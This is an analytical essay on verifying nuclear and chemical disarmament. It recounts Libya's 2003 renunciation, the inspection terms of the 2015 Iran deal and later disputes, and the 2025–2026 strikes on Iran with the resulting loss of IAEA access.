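As the bombing of Iraq began in March 2003, a British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Libya. Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the leader Muammar Gaddafi, and Musa Kusa, the head of foreign intelligence, wanted to "clear the air" about their country's weapons programs. Libya had accepted nuclear safeguards in 1980 and had secretly been trying to build a bomb for most of the time since. In December 2003, it renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and let American and British experts take much of the equipment away.

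### Nine months of secret talks

Libya, Britain and the United States already had a secret channel for discussing the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair decided to use it to find out whether Gaddafi was serious about disarming, according to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), which draws on interviews with nine former officials. Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, led the American side.

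At the first meeting, in mid-April, Kusa said that Libya had broken nearly every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested that it would end the programs but wanted a "sign of good faith" first, and he did not mention verification. Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing until it could see for itself. Meetings in May and August did not settle this. In September, Gaddafi received Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986, ranted for almost 15 minutes and then said that he wanted to "clean the file". He grew angry again at the idea of inspections but allowed that "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable. Kappes accepted this wording because he needed the access.

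All this time Libya was buying nuclear equipment from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold enrichment technology through a network of foreign companies. American and British agents had penetrated the network, and in the autumn they learned that a German-flagged ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 3 October, with German and Italian consent, the ship docked at Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed five 40-foot containers labeled as used machine parts.

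Four days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They said people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. This may have been true, since very few Libyans knew about the talks, but it did not explain why Kusa had said nothing about the purchases. Libya then agreed to the visit it had resisted since April.

The first team of experts was in Libya from 19 to 29 October. Many of the officials they met said little, and some seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty, much as Iraqi officials had doubted Saddam's orders to cooperate. The team packed its bags and threatened to leave, which won a few concessions. When the Libyans showed them one type of Scud missile, the experts asked where the longer-range Scud-Cs were. They went home knowing that Libya's account of its nuclear program was incomplete.

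In late November Kappes and his British counterpart showed the Libyans more of what they knew. A second team visited Libya from 1 to 12 December and learned far more. The Libyans admitted to having a nuclear weapons program, 25 tons of mustard agent, a smaller amount of nerve agent, weapon designs from Khan, and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich.

The two sides then argued about what Libya would say in public. At a meeting in London on 16 December, the Libyans produced a draft with no admission that Libya had banned weapons, and they agreed to name each type only after six hours. Blair telephoned Gaddafi on the 18th and promised that Britain and the United States would respond warmly to a clear statement. Libya's foreign minister made one the next day, and Gaddafi endorsed it in writing.

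### What intelligence had right and wrong

A presidential commission later compared American estimates with what Libya disclosed. *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Libya, calls the episode mostly a success for American intelligence, but the record varied by type of weapon.

| | American estimate beforehand | What Libya disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Khan had supplied centrifuge equipment and uranium hexafluoride; a warhead possible by 2007 | Parts for thousands of centrifuges, about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and weapon designs, but no enriched uranium |
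| Mustard agent | At most about 100 tonnes | About 24 tonnes |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 | More than 3,500, all unfilled |
| Biological | At least small-scale research | Plans that one official said Gaddafi had dropped before 1993 |
| Missiles | Efforts to extend the range of Scuds, with foreign help | Scud-Cs and a program that broadly matched the estimate |

Analysts knew what Libya had bought but overestimated its ability to use it. In 1999 they thought a warhead possible by 2015, and in 2001 they brought the date forward to 2007 after learning of new purchases. But Libya successfully tested its first single centrifuge only in October 2000 and never finished a cascade, the linked set of machines needed to enrich uranium in useful amounts. The commission found the same error in the estimates on Iraq.

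The mustard figures could easily have caused a crisis. By Washington's upper estimate, Libya had failed to account for about 76 tonnes, and similar gaps had been part of the case for war in Iraq. American officials accepted the Libyan figure, and nothing found since suggests they were wrong. Washington had based its estimate on how much mustard Libya could have produced, which is a poor guide to how much it did produce.

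### Removing and checking the weapons

Because Libya wanted the weapons gone, the removal was quick. An American C-17 transport plane landed at a former American air base near Tripoli on the evening of 25 January 2004, as Tobey recounted in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (2014). The plane removed the uranium hexafluoride, the most important centrifuge parts and the guidance sets for the Scud-Cs. In March, a ship carried away the heavier items, including the missiles and their launchers, the remaining centrifuge parts, a uranium conversion plant that Libya had never run, and 38 tons of special steel used in centrifuges. The teams also supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 empty chemical munitions. Donald Mahley, who headed the operation, said his hosts almost always took him promptly to any place he asked to see.

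On 10 March 2004, the IAEA's board found that Libya had violated its safeguards agreement. The board reported the violation to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for acting to correct it. A state needs to expect similar treatment before it discloses a violation, because otherwise the disclosure would be used as evidence for punishing it.

The IAEA took more than four years to reconstruct the history of Libya's nuclear program. Its inspectors had access to everything they asked for, but the Arms Control Association reported in 2004 that Libya could not always document its account. The inspectors therefore relied heavily on evidence from outside the country. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) describes how they interviewed members of Khan's network, traced payments and shipments,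 and sampled centrifuge parts supplied by Pakistan. The samples supported Libya's claim that traces of enriched uranium on its equipment had come from abroad.

The outside evidence also exposed omissions. Libya's first timeline dated its dealings with Khan from 1995. In 2007 members of the network told the agency about earlier contacts, and Libya then described a meeting with Khan in January 1984 and a purchase agreed by 1991. Engineers confirmed that in 1986 they had designed a plant to separate about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. It was for a hot, dry country, and they could not identify the client. Libya had an incomplete set of the designs on microfiche and could not explain in detail how it had obtained them.

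The International Atomic Energy Agency called Libya's account of buying its newer centrifuges "consistent", meaning that the evidence supported it. It called Libya's claim that it had never worked on the weapon designs "not inconsistent", meaning that nothing contradicted it but there was too little information to confirm it. It gave the same description to Libya's account of the program as a whole. The agency also couldn't identify who had made the uranium hexafluoride. In September 2008 it declared that the issues it had reported to its board were no longer outstanding, although it continued to look for undeclared work as a matter of routine.

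### Confessing what the other side already knows

*They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the case, argues that Libya consistently admitted only what the United States and Britain already knew. The empty bombs seem to be an exception, since Libya declared far more of them than American analysts expected. But the nuclear disclosures fit the pattern well, which makes them weaker evidence of candor than they appear to be.

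Suppose a government has secretly identified ten of a rival's sites. If the rival declares 36 sites without knowing which ten the government has found, and nine of the ten are on the list, the government can estimate that the declaration covers about 90 percent of the total and omits about four sites. If the government shows the rival all ten first, the rival will list them whatever else it is hiding, so the government can't use the match to estimate how many other sites are missing.

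In October, Kappes and his colleagues could tell that the Libyans were holding back because the Libyans did not know how much their visitors knew. In November, Kappes and his colleagues showed them more of the evidence to get a fuller confession. This worked, but it made the December admissions a poorer test of honesty. A government in this position should keep part of what it knows in reserve.

Even then, the estimate assumes that the sites intelligence agencies find are typical of all sites. Small, quiet sites are easier for a state to leave out and harder for a foreign agency to find, so the true number missing will often be higher than estimated.

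### The shells found in 2011

Libya began destroying its mustard agent in October 2010, almost seven years after promising to give it up. It had eliminated about 13.5 tonnes, or 54 percent of the declared amount, when a heating unit failed in February 2011. Protests against Gaddafi turned into civil war that month. The OPCW (2011) sent inspectors back in November to check whether anyone had diverted the chemicals stored in the desert at Ruwagha, and they found the declared stockpile intact, the Mail & Guardian reported.

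On 1 November the new Libyan government had told the OPCW about chemical weapons that Gaddafi had never declared. They were at two hidden sites, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview*. Inspectors examined them in January 2012 and identified mustard agent and chemical munitions, mainly artillery shells. An OPCW spokesman told CBS News that the shells were not loaded. He may have meant only some of them, because the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) lists 1.6 tonnes of mustard loaded in projectiles, bombs and bomb cartridges.

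The new declaration brought Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. The loaded munitions held about 6 percent of that total, so the 2004 declaration was nearly complete by weight, but it left out the most militarily important part. Bulk agent in storage tanks is little use on a battlefield, and Libya had crushed its empty bombs, so the undeclared munitions were the only chemical weapons it is known to have had ready to fire.

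Tobey treats this as cheating by Gaddafi. It may have been, but there is no known order to hide the shells, and in Iraq some officials had hidden material on their own initiative. The American and British teams missed the shells despite excellent access, because access helps only with places that inspectors think to visit. The full account emerged only after Gaddafi's government fell, as later happened with the Assad government's chemical declaration in Syria.

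Libya finished destroying its bulk mustard on 4 May 2013 and its loaded munitions by 26 January 2014. The last batch of munitions included 517 artillery projectiles and eight 250-kilogram bombs, according to Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014). Libya still had hundreds of tonnes of precursor chemicals, which it shipped out in 2016, when armed groups were fighting over much of the country. A German plant finished destroying them in late 2017, almost fourteen years after Gaddafi's announcement.

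### Why Gaddafi gave up the weapons

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's disarmament. Cheney liked to point out that Gaddafi made his announcement only days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December 2003. The dates don't support this, because the second team of experts had left Libya on 12 December with most of the important admissions. At most, the capture affected the argument over the public statement, and accounts differ even on that. Robert Joseph, the White House official who led the American side in London, sensed that it weighed heavily on the Libyans. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that it made Gaddafi balk until Blair telephoned.

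The invasion of Iraq is a better explanation for Libya's decision to disarm, since Libya made its approach as the war began. Martin Indyk, who had led secret American talks with Libya in 1999 and 2000, argued that Libyan disarmament "did not require a war with Iraq". But around the time of those talks Libya ordered 5,000 centrifuges, and it later doubled the order. This suggests that Gaddafi had not yet decided to trade the program away, though he may have wanted more to trade.

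Sanctions and export controls also mattered. Libya needed foreign investment for its decaying oil industry, and Kappes recalled seeing a modern clinic that stood idle for lack of trained staff. Export controls had pushed Libya toward inferior suppliers, and the presidential commission thought the weapons program's slow progress might have helped persuade Gaddafi to abandon it. Braut-Hegghammer considered Libya's effort "better described as a plan than a program". If that is right, Gaddafi gave up less than news reports suggested, and the case is a poor guide to how governments with working programs would act. *They Will Laugh at Us* objects that Libya's leaders had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and believed they were only a few years from a bomb.

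Jentleson and Whytock (2006), in *Who "Won" Libya?*, argue against treating force and diplomacy as alternatives. They compare three periods of American policy and find that coercive diplomacy failed under President Reagan, had mixed results from 1989 to 1998 and succeeded after that. In their account, coercive diplomacy works when the demand is limited enough for the means available, when each side's concessions depend on the other's, and when the target believes that refusal will harm it. The crucial step was to demand a change of policy rather than of regime. They also stress the role of Libya's economy and domestic politics.

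*They Will Laugh at Us* agrees about regime change but argues that threats had been credible since 1986 and that Gaddafi kept defying them. On this view, he lacked a reason to believe that disarming would make him safe until late 2003. Secrecy helped provide one by keeping out American hawks and others who might have wrecked a deal. The chapter rates the credibility of American assurances as low in March 2003 and high in December. But hindsight could easily have shaped that rating, and other things changed between those months, above all the seizure of the centrifuge parts.

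Of the possible reasons Libya let inspectors in, the seizure fits the timing best. Libya had refused for six months to let anyone check its claims, but a team was in the country less than two weeks after the British confronted it over the ship. The seizure may also have reassured Gaddafi. Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet way the Americans handled it convinced his father that they did not mean to humiliate him. War and economic need probably brought Libya to the talks, but they had not been enough to get inspectors in.

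### What Gaddafi's fall did to later bargains

Libya got much of what it wanted at first. The United States lifted most economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, though Gaddafi complained that the rewards were too small. In February 2011, his forces attacked protesters and rebels. The Security Council authorized military action to protect civilians, NATO bombed his forces for seven months, and in October rebels caught and killed him.

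Whether the West broke its word depends on what it had promised. According to Tobey, Bush offered Libya only a return to the community of nations. Saif al-Islam said in an interview that the United States had also offered security guarantees. Even if it had, it is hard to see how such a guarantee could have covered Gaddafi's war on his own people.

Other governments took Libya as a warning against disarming. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave it defenseless before an invasion. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi that week for packing up his nuclear equipment and handing it to the West. In 2017, the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that the lesson of Libya for other states was never to give up any nuclear weapons they had.

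Such statements are weak evidence of what these governments would otherwise have done. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fate in 2011 cannot have caused its program, and a government that wants to keep its weapons will welcome a good argument for keeping them. Iran still signed a nuclear agreement in 2015, although the agreement let it keep its enrichment plants.

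It is also doubtful that refusing the bargain would have saved Gaddafi. In 2003 Libya had no working cascade, and its supplier's network was about to collapse. He might still have had no bomb by 2011, or he might have provoked an attack sooner by continuing the program. His chemical weapons did not protect him either. NATO intervened although it knew that Libya still had more than 11 tonnes of declared mustard agent, and the hidden shells could not deter governments that did not know about them.

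A government weighing a similar offer has reason to be wary because disarming did not save Gaddafi, even if it is unsure that a bomb would have. Removing centrifuges takes weeks and rebuilding the program takes years, while a new president can abandon a promise of good relations in a day. This is the commitment problem again, but here the disarmed state has to trust the other side.

The example has since become an obstacle to talks. In April 2018 John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea. He meant the shipments of 2004, but North Korea took him to mean Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011. President Trump disowned the model in May, but he also seemed to have the overthrow in mind, because he said that something similar would happen to North Korea if it refused a deal. A week later, after an angry North Korean statement about Libya, he canceled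 his summit with Kim Jong Un, though the two men did meet in June.

In April 2025 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that a deal with Iran would be worth having only if it followed the Libyan example, with Americans supervising the destruction of Iran's nuclear plants. Iranian officials rejected this and insisted on keeping enrichment, which would leave Iran with that capability if the other side broke the agreement.

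## Iran, 2015–2021: access and clarification under the nuclear deal

On 14 July 2015, Iran made a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran kept its enrichment plants but accepted limits on them and much closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal also set out what would happen if the IAEA suspected a secret site.

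### Following the uranium and the centrifuges

Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, to a few percent for power reactors and about 90 percent for bombs. For 15 years, the deal barred Iran from enriching above 3.67 percent, enriching anywhere but its Natanz plant, or keeping more than 300 kilograms of the product. For the first ten years, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. Moniz (2015), then the US energy secretary, who had helped negotiate the deal, said in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Armed Services* that the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb would rise from two or three months to at least a year.

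Iran could have escaped these limits by building a secret plant, but it would have needed uranium and centrifuges to run one. The deal's text, part of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, let inspectors track both from an early stage. Iran had to declare every rotor tube (the spinning part of a centrifuge) and the machines that made them. To supply a secret plant, it would have had to divert parts and uranium that inspectors were monitoring or duplicate the whole supply chain, which would have given foreign intelligence more to find.

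| What inspectors could check | How | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | Tracking from every source to the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | Counting, seals and cameras | 20 years |
| Enrichment at Natanz | Access as often as daily, automatic measurement | 15 years |
| Centrifuges in storage | Continuous monitoring | 15 years |
| Suspected secret sites | Access within 24 days | 15 years |

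Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which supplements ordinary safeguards. Under the Protocol, a state declares more and inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places, sometimes with only 24 hours' notice. The Protocol has no expiry date, but also no quick way to settle a dispute if the state refuses a visit.

### The 24-day clock

Under the nuclear deal, if the IAEA suspected forbidden work at an undeclared place, it first had to tell Iran why and request clarification. This stage had no deadline. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and the deal's time limit ran from that request.

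Iran then had 14 days to let inspectors in or agree with the agency on another way to resolve the concern. If they could not agree, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Iran and the other seven parties each had one vote on the commission, and a decision needed five. As the Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* pointed out, Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision without help from a Western member.

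If Iran still refused, any other party could complain to the Security Council. The old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that decision. A complaint on day 24 could bring sanctions back on day 54. The failed draft resolution on Iraq in March 2003 would similarly have required a Council vote to prevent action rather than to authorize it.

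Iran had accepted these terms in advance and knew the penalty, so a refusal on day 24 would have been much stronger evidence of guilt than refusing an ad hoc demand. But the agency had to give Iran its reasons and relevant information, which could show Iran where its concealment had failed.

### What Iran could remove in 24 days

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared the rule to giving drug dealers 24 days' notice, time to flush their drugs down the toilet. Moniz replied, in The Hill's *Obama aide*, that inspectors would still find traces of nuclear work. His department had tested this with very small amounts of uranium and had failed to clean them up, according to Politico's *Moniz* (2015). Uranium decays too slowly for the traces to disappear on their own, so a cheat would have to find and remove them.

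Both sides cited Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. The IAEA asked for access in February 2003, and Iran cleaned the site during the six months of argument that followed. Samples still revealed nuclear work, which Moniz took as proof that cleaning fails. In his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) answered that Iran had merely forgotten to replace a ventilation duct and would have learned from the mistake. From late 2003, Iran demolished another suspected site, Lavisan-Shian, and scraped away the earth. Inspectors later found no nuclear material there.

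Albright thought that in 24 days Iran could probably hide high-explosive tests, a small centrifuge factory, or an enrichment plant that was designed for quick removal and had at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges. He did not think it could hide thousands of centrifuges, a reactor, or explosive tests that used natural uranium.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, was most worried about workshops making uranium parts for a bomb. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*, he said the equipment could be removed in a night or two and the rooms renovated in less than three weeks. Kelley (2016), a former IAEA inspector, disputed this example, arguing that turning uranium gas into metal parts leaves many kinds of traces. Much of the dispute was therefore about work that involves little or no uranium.

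Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a site was used for banned work, and a search on day 24 finds nothing. If the suspected work involved uranium, and such a search would detect it 95 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 3 percent. If the government suspected explosive tests, which the search would detect only 20 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 35 percent. These detection rates are invented, but the difference between them explains how Moniz and Albright could both be largely right.

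A single convincing trace could have been enough to prove a violation and bring back sanctions. A government considering a strike would also need to know where the equipment had gone, which it could not learn from a swab of an empty room.

### The roadmap on past weapons work

On the day of the deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a "roadmap" for settling questions the agency had raised in 2011 about weapons research. Ten rounds of talks in 2012 and 2013 had made no progress on them. The roadmap required Iran to submit written explanations by 15 August, answer follow-up questions and finish by 15 October. Iran would get sanctions relief only if it took these steps.

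The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) shows how Iran answered the agency's questions. Iran said it had developed fast, precise detonators to prevent accidents with ordinary explosives. Such detonators can also set off a nuclear bomb. Iran gave the agency five examples of accidents, but their dates did not fit those of the detonator work. It later listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. It also confirmed that a foreign weapons expert had worked in the country from 1996 to 2001, but said he was making nanodiamonds.

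Inspectors also visited two workshops that appeared in documents about fitting a new payload to a missile. The workshops matched the documents, which made the documents more credible but did not prove what the workshops had made. Iran refused to discuss some computer modeling of explosives, saying the modeling was for conventional weapons.

### Sampling at Parchin

The hardest question concerned a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Other governments had told the IAEA that Iran installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000 for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. The agency asked for access in February 2012. In the following years, satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five structures nearby and scraping the ground.

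In September 2015 Iran let the agency obtain samples, but Iranians collected them by wiping the surfaces themselves. Iran's spokesman said no inspectors were present. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Samples taken at Iran’s Parchin military site, IAEA says* (2015). In the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015), Heinonen said he knew of no other such investigation in which the suspected country had collected its own samples.

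Amano visited the building on 20 September and found no cylinder. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for making explosives there, but the samples contained no trace of explosives or their ingredients. The renovation might have removed those traces, so their absence alone was weak evidence against Iran's story. New satellite images also supported the earlier reports of a cylinder, and the agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account. It found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It said Iran's building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

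The agency could therefore reject Iran's explanation without being able to prove its suspicion. If the samples had supported Iran, the result would have been hard to trust because Iranians had collected them.

### Closing the file

The IAEA concluded on 2 December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003. Some work continued afterwards, including computer modeling of a nuclear explosive up to 2009, but none of it went beyond studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had no credible evidence of such work after 2009. Iran still denied ever having had a weapons program.

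The agency's board closed the investigation that month anyway, a step the parties needed before the deal could take effect. The roadmap required Iran to take part but did not require a confession. Albright had warned that accepting this would teach Iran and others that obstruction works. He also argued that inspectors could not be sure the work had stopped without knowing who had done it, where, and how far they had got. The Obama administration replied that it already knew enough about Iran's past work to check its future conduct. Like Clinton in 1994, it had a practical reason to accept less than a confession, because limits on current production mattered more than a full history.

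### Compliance and the American withdrawal

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required reductions, and sanctions relief began. Until the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, the agency regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits, except that it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The agency certified that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, but it was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared material.

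FDD (2017), a Washington research institute critical of the deal, counted 402 inspections in 2016, up from 211 in 2013. Inspectors spent 1,042 working days on them in 2016, down from 2,170 in 2015. Working days are a poor measure of what inspectors could detect, since Iran was by then running far fewer centrifuges and automatic instruments did some of the work.

President Trump objected to the deal's terms for access to military sites, its expiry dates and its failure to restrain Iran's missiles. The deal did not exempt any site from inspection. Its only provision on military sites was that inspectors should not aim to interfere with military activities. Iranian leaders nevertheless said in public that they would keep inspectors out of military bases. The deal also banned computer models of nuclear explosions, which inspectors can hardly detect by visiting a building.

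The argument over expiry dates was another form of the commitment problem. Albright predicted that Iran would install many advanced centrifuges after year 13 and that after year 15 it might need only days to make enough material for a bomb, so inspectors might discover the attempt too late. Moniz stressed that the Additional Protocol would remain and that the United States would give up none of its options. Albright doubted that American leverage would last, since the United States had been poorly placed to stop North Korea ten years after the 1994 agreement. Defenders of the deal could still point out that without it Iran was already two or three months from having enough material for a bomb.

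The deal did not limit missiles. The Security Council had earlier forbidden Iran to work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but in 2015 it only "called upon" Iran not to do so, for up to eight years. Defenders of the deal argued that such missiles were far less dangerous without nuclear warheads, and that demanding missile limits as well could have prevented agreement on the nuclear limits.

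The predictions about expiry were never tested, because the United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019.

### Turquzabad

A week before the withdrawal, Netanyahu presented files on Iran's old weapons program that Israeli agents had stolen in Tehran. The IAEA (2018) responded by restating its 2015 findings. In September, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had hidden nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, and called on the agency to inspect it.

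When inspectors went there in 2019, the shipping containers were gone. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2019), which Albright heads, Iran had removed items before Netanyahu's speech and later spread earth and rubble where containers had stood. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium.

The particles showed that nuclear material or contaminated equipment had been at Turquzabad, but not how much or where it had gone. According to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, the agency eventually concluded that the site had stored nuclear material and contaminated equipment from other places, including Lavisan-Shian. An inspection before Iran removed the containers could have revealed far more, though the agency would have had to know about them in time.

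### Two more sites, refused and then opened

In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more old sites, which it later named as Varamin and "Marivan". The agency suspected that one of them had been used to process uranium ore in 2003, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog has 'serious concern' at Iran denying inspections* (2020). Iran refused. Kamalvandi (2020) defended the refusal on legal grounds in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, calling the evidence fake and objecting to requests based on Israeli espionage.

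The agency had made these requests under the Additional Protocol, so the 24-day limit did not apply. The limit might not have helped anyway, because only four Western votes remained on the Joint Commission and five were needed. Iran agreed to both visits in August, after the agency's board had called on it to cooperate and inspectors had waited about seven months.

Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at both sites. At Varamin, the particles had apparently survived for about 17 years, even though most of the buildings were demolished in 2004. This strongly supports Moniz's claim about uranium traces, though thorough demolition can sometimes remove them, as it did at Lavisan-Shian.

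Iran's refusal was poor evidence of current weapons work because the suspected activity was old. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Failure to Comply with IAEA Investigation Raises Concerns* argued in 2020 that Iran had probably broken its safeguards agreement but that its past work posed no new threat. But an honest account of that work could have led inspectors to material that still existed.

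Iran did not give one. In June 2021 Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, reported that Iran had answered none of his questions about two locations and had sent a statement about another without supporting documents. Iran later blamed sabotage for the contamination, according to Iran Daily's *Israel behind ‘sabotage, contamination’ in disputed sites*. Sabotage could explain the particles, but not why Iran had cleared Turquzabad before anyone publicly accused it.

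The agency dropped its questions about Marivan in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found no technically credible explanation for Turquzabad, Varamin or Lavisan-Shian. The agency judged that all three had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Its 2015 assessment had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material beyond what measurement errors could explain. The later visits therefore support Albright's view that the board closed the file too soon.

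### Monitoring shrinks in 2021

In November 2020 assassins used a remotely operated machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist the IAEA had identified as leader of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and the Iranian parliament passed a law to cut back inspections unless sanctions eased. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring.

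Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. Cameras at centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the cameras. Iran agreed only in December to let the agency replace the cameras there, and in 2022 it removed the remaining monitoring equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated two weeks before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, says the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production.

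Inspectors could count the centrifuges at declared plants, but they no longer knew how many Iran had made. If a workshop made 50 a month, for example, ten months without monitoring would leave up to 500 unaccounted for. A few hundred advanced centrifuges were enough for the kind of small plant that Albright had thought Iran could remove and hide within 24 days. Tracking the rotors had been the deal's best protection against such a plant.

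## Iran, 2025–2026: deadlines, strikes and the loss of inspection

By early 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the nuclear deal's limit of 3.67 percent. In March President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing a new agreement and giving him about two months to reach one. More American deadlines followed. By December 2026 Israel and the United States had gone to war with Iran twice, and the IAEA no longer knew where Iran's enriched uranium was.

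### Sixty days, then two weeks

Talks began in Oman on 12 April 2025. American envoys first spoke of capping enrichment and verifying the cap, but soon demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether. Iran offered limits and closer inspection but insisted on keeping its enrichment plants. The two sides disagreed much more about whether Iran could keep those plants than about inspection.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, according to an IAEA report of February 2026. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but canceled when Israel began bombing that day.

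Trump pointed out that it was day 61. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days later. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since suggested that the board's resolution gave the attackers political cover, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. It may have, but it did not cause the attack, since Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024.

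On 17 June Trump demanded Iran's "unconditional surrender". Two days later he said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. Iran said it would consider diplomacy once the bombing stopped. American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, three days into the two weeks. Commercial satellite images from 19 June showed trucks lined up outside Fordow, so Iran may have used even this short delay to move equipment or uranium. The fighting ended on 24 June.

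### A European deadline about inspection

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the 30-day process for restoring the UN sanctions that the nuclear deal had lifted. They offered to postpone the restoration for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. This was the clearest inspection demand of the two years, and the threatened penalty was economic.

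Iran had suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July. On 9 September, Araghchi and Grossi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return to all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The agreement did not satisfy the Europeans, who wanted actual access, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran never took steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended it on 20 November, when the board demanded a full account of the uranium.

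The Europeans imposed the sanctions they had threatened, on the date they had set. This left them with little else to threaten, and inspectors still had no access to the bombed plants.

### Ten to fifteen days

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026 as the United States sent aircraft carriers to the region. On 19 February Trump told reporters that "10, 15 days, pretty much maximum" should be enough for a deal, according to The Media Line's *President Trump Gives Iran '10-15' Days To Accept a Deal*. He wanted an end to all enrichment and limits on Iran's missiles. National Herald's *Trump gives Iran 10–15 day deadline for nuclear deal* reports that Iran was willing to limit enrichment under strict international inspection but refused to negotiate over missiles.

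Grossi advised both sides on verification at a meeting in Geneva on 26 February. The mediator reported progress, and technical talks were due in Vienna the following week. On 28 February, nine days after Trump's statement, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei.

News reports leave it unclear which nuclear sites were hit in this war. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) lists new strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026), mentions new strikes on nuclear facilities without naming them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, describes satellite images showing damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 meters from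 the power reactor at Bushehr. The images also showed severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, which the agency does not class as a nuclear facility. The report mentions no new damage at Fordow or Isfahan. The attackers therefore hit nuclear sites again, but as of early June there was no confirmed sign that they had destroyed much of what survived the 2025 strikes.

### Threats withdrawn and renewed

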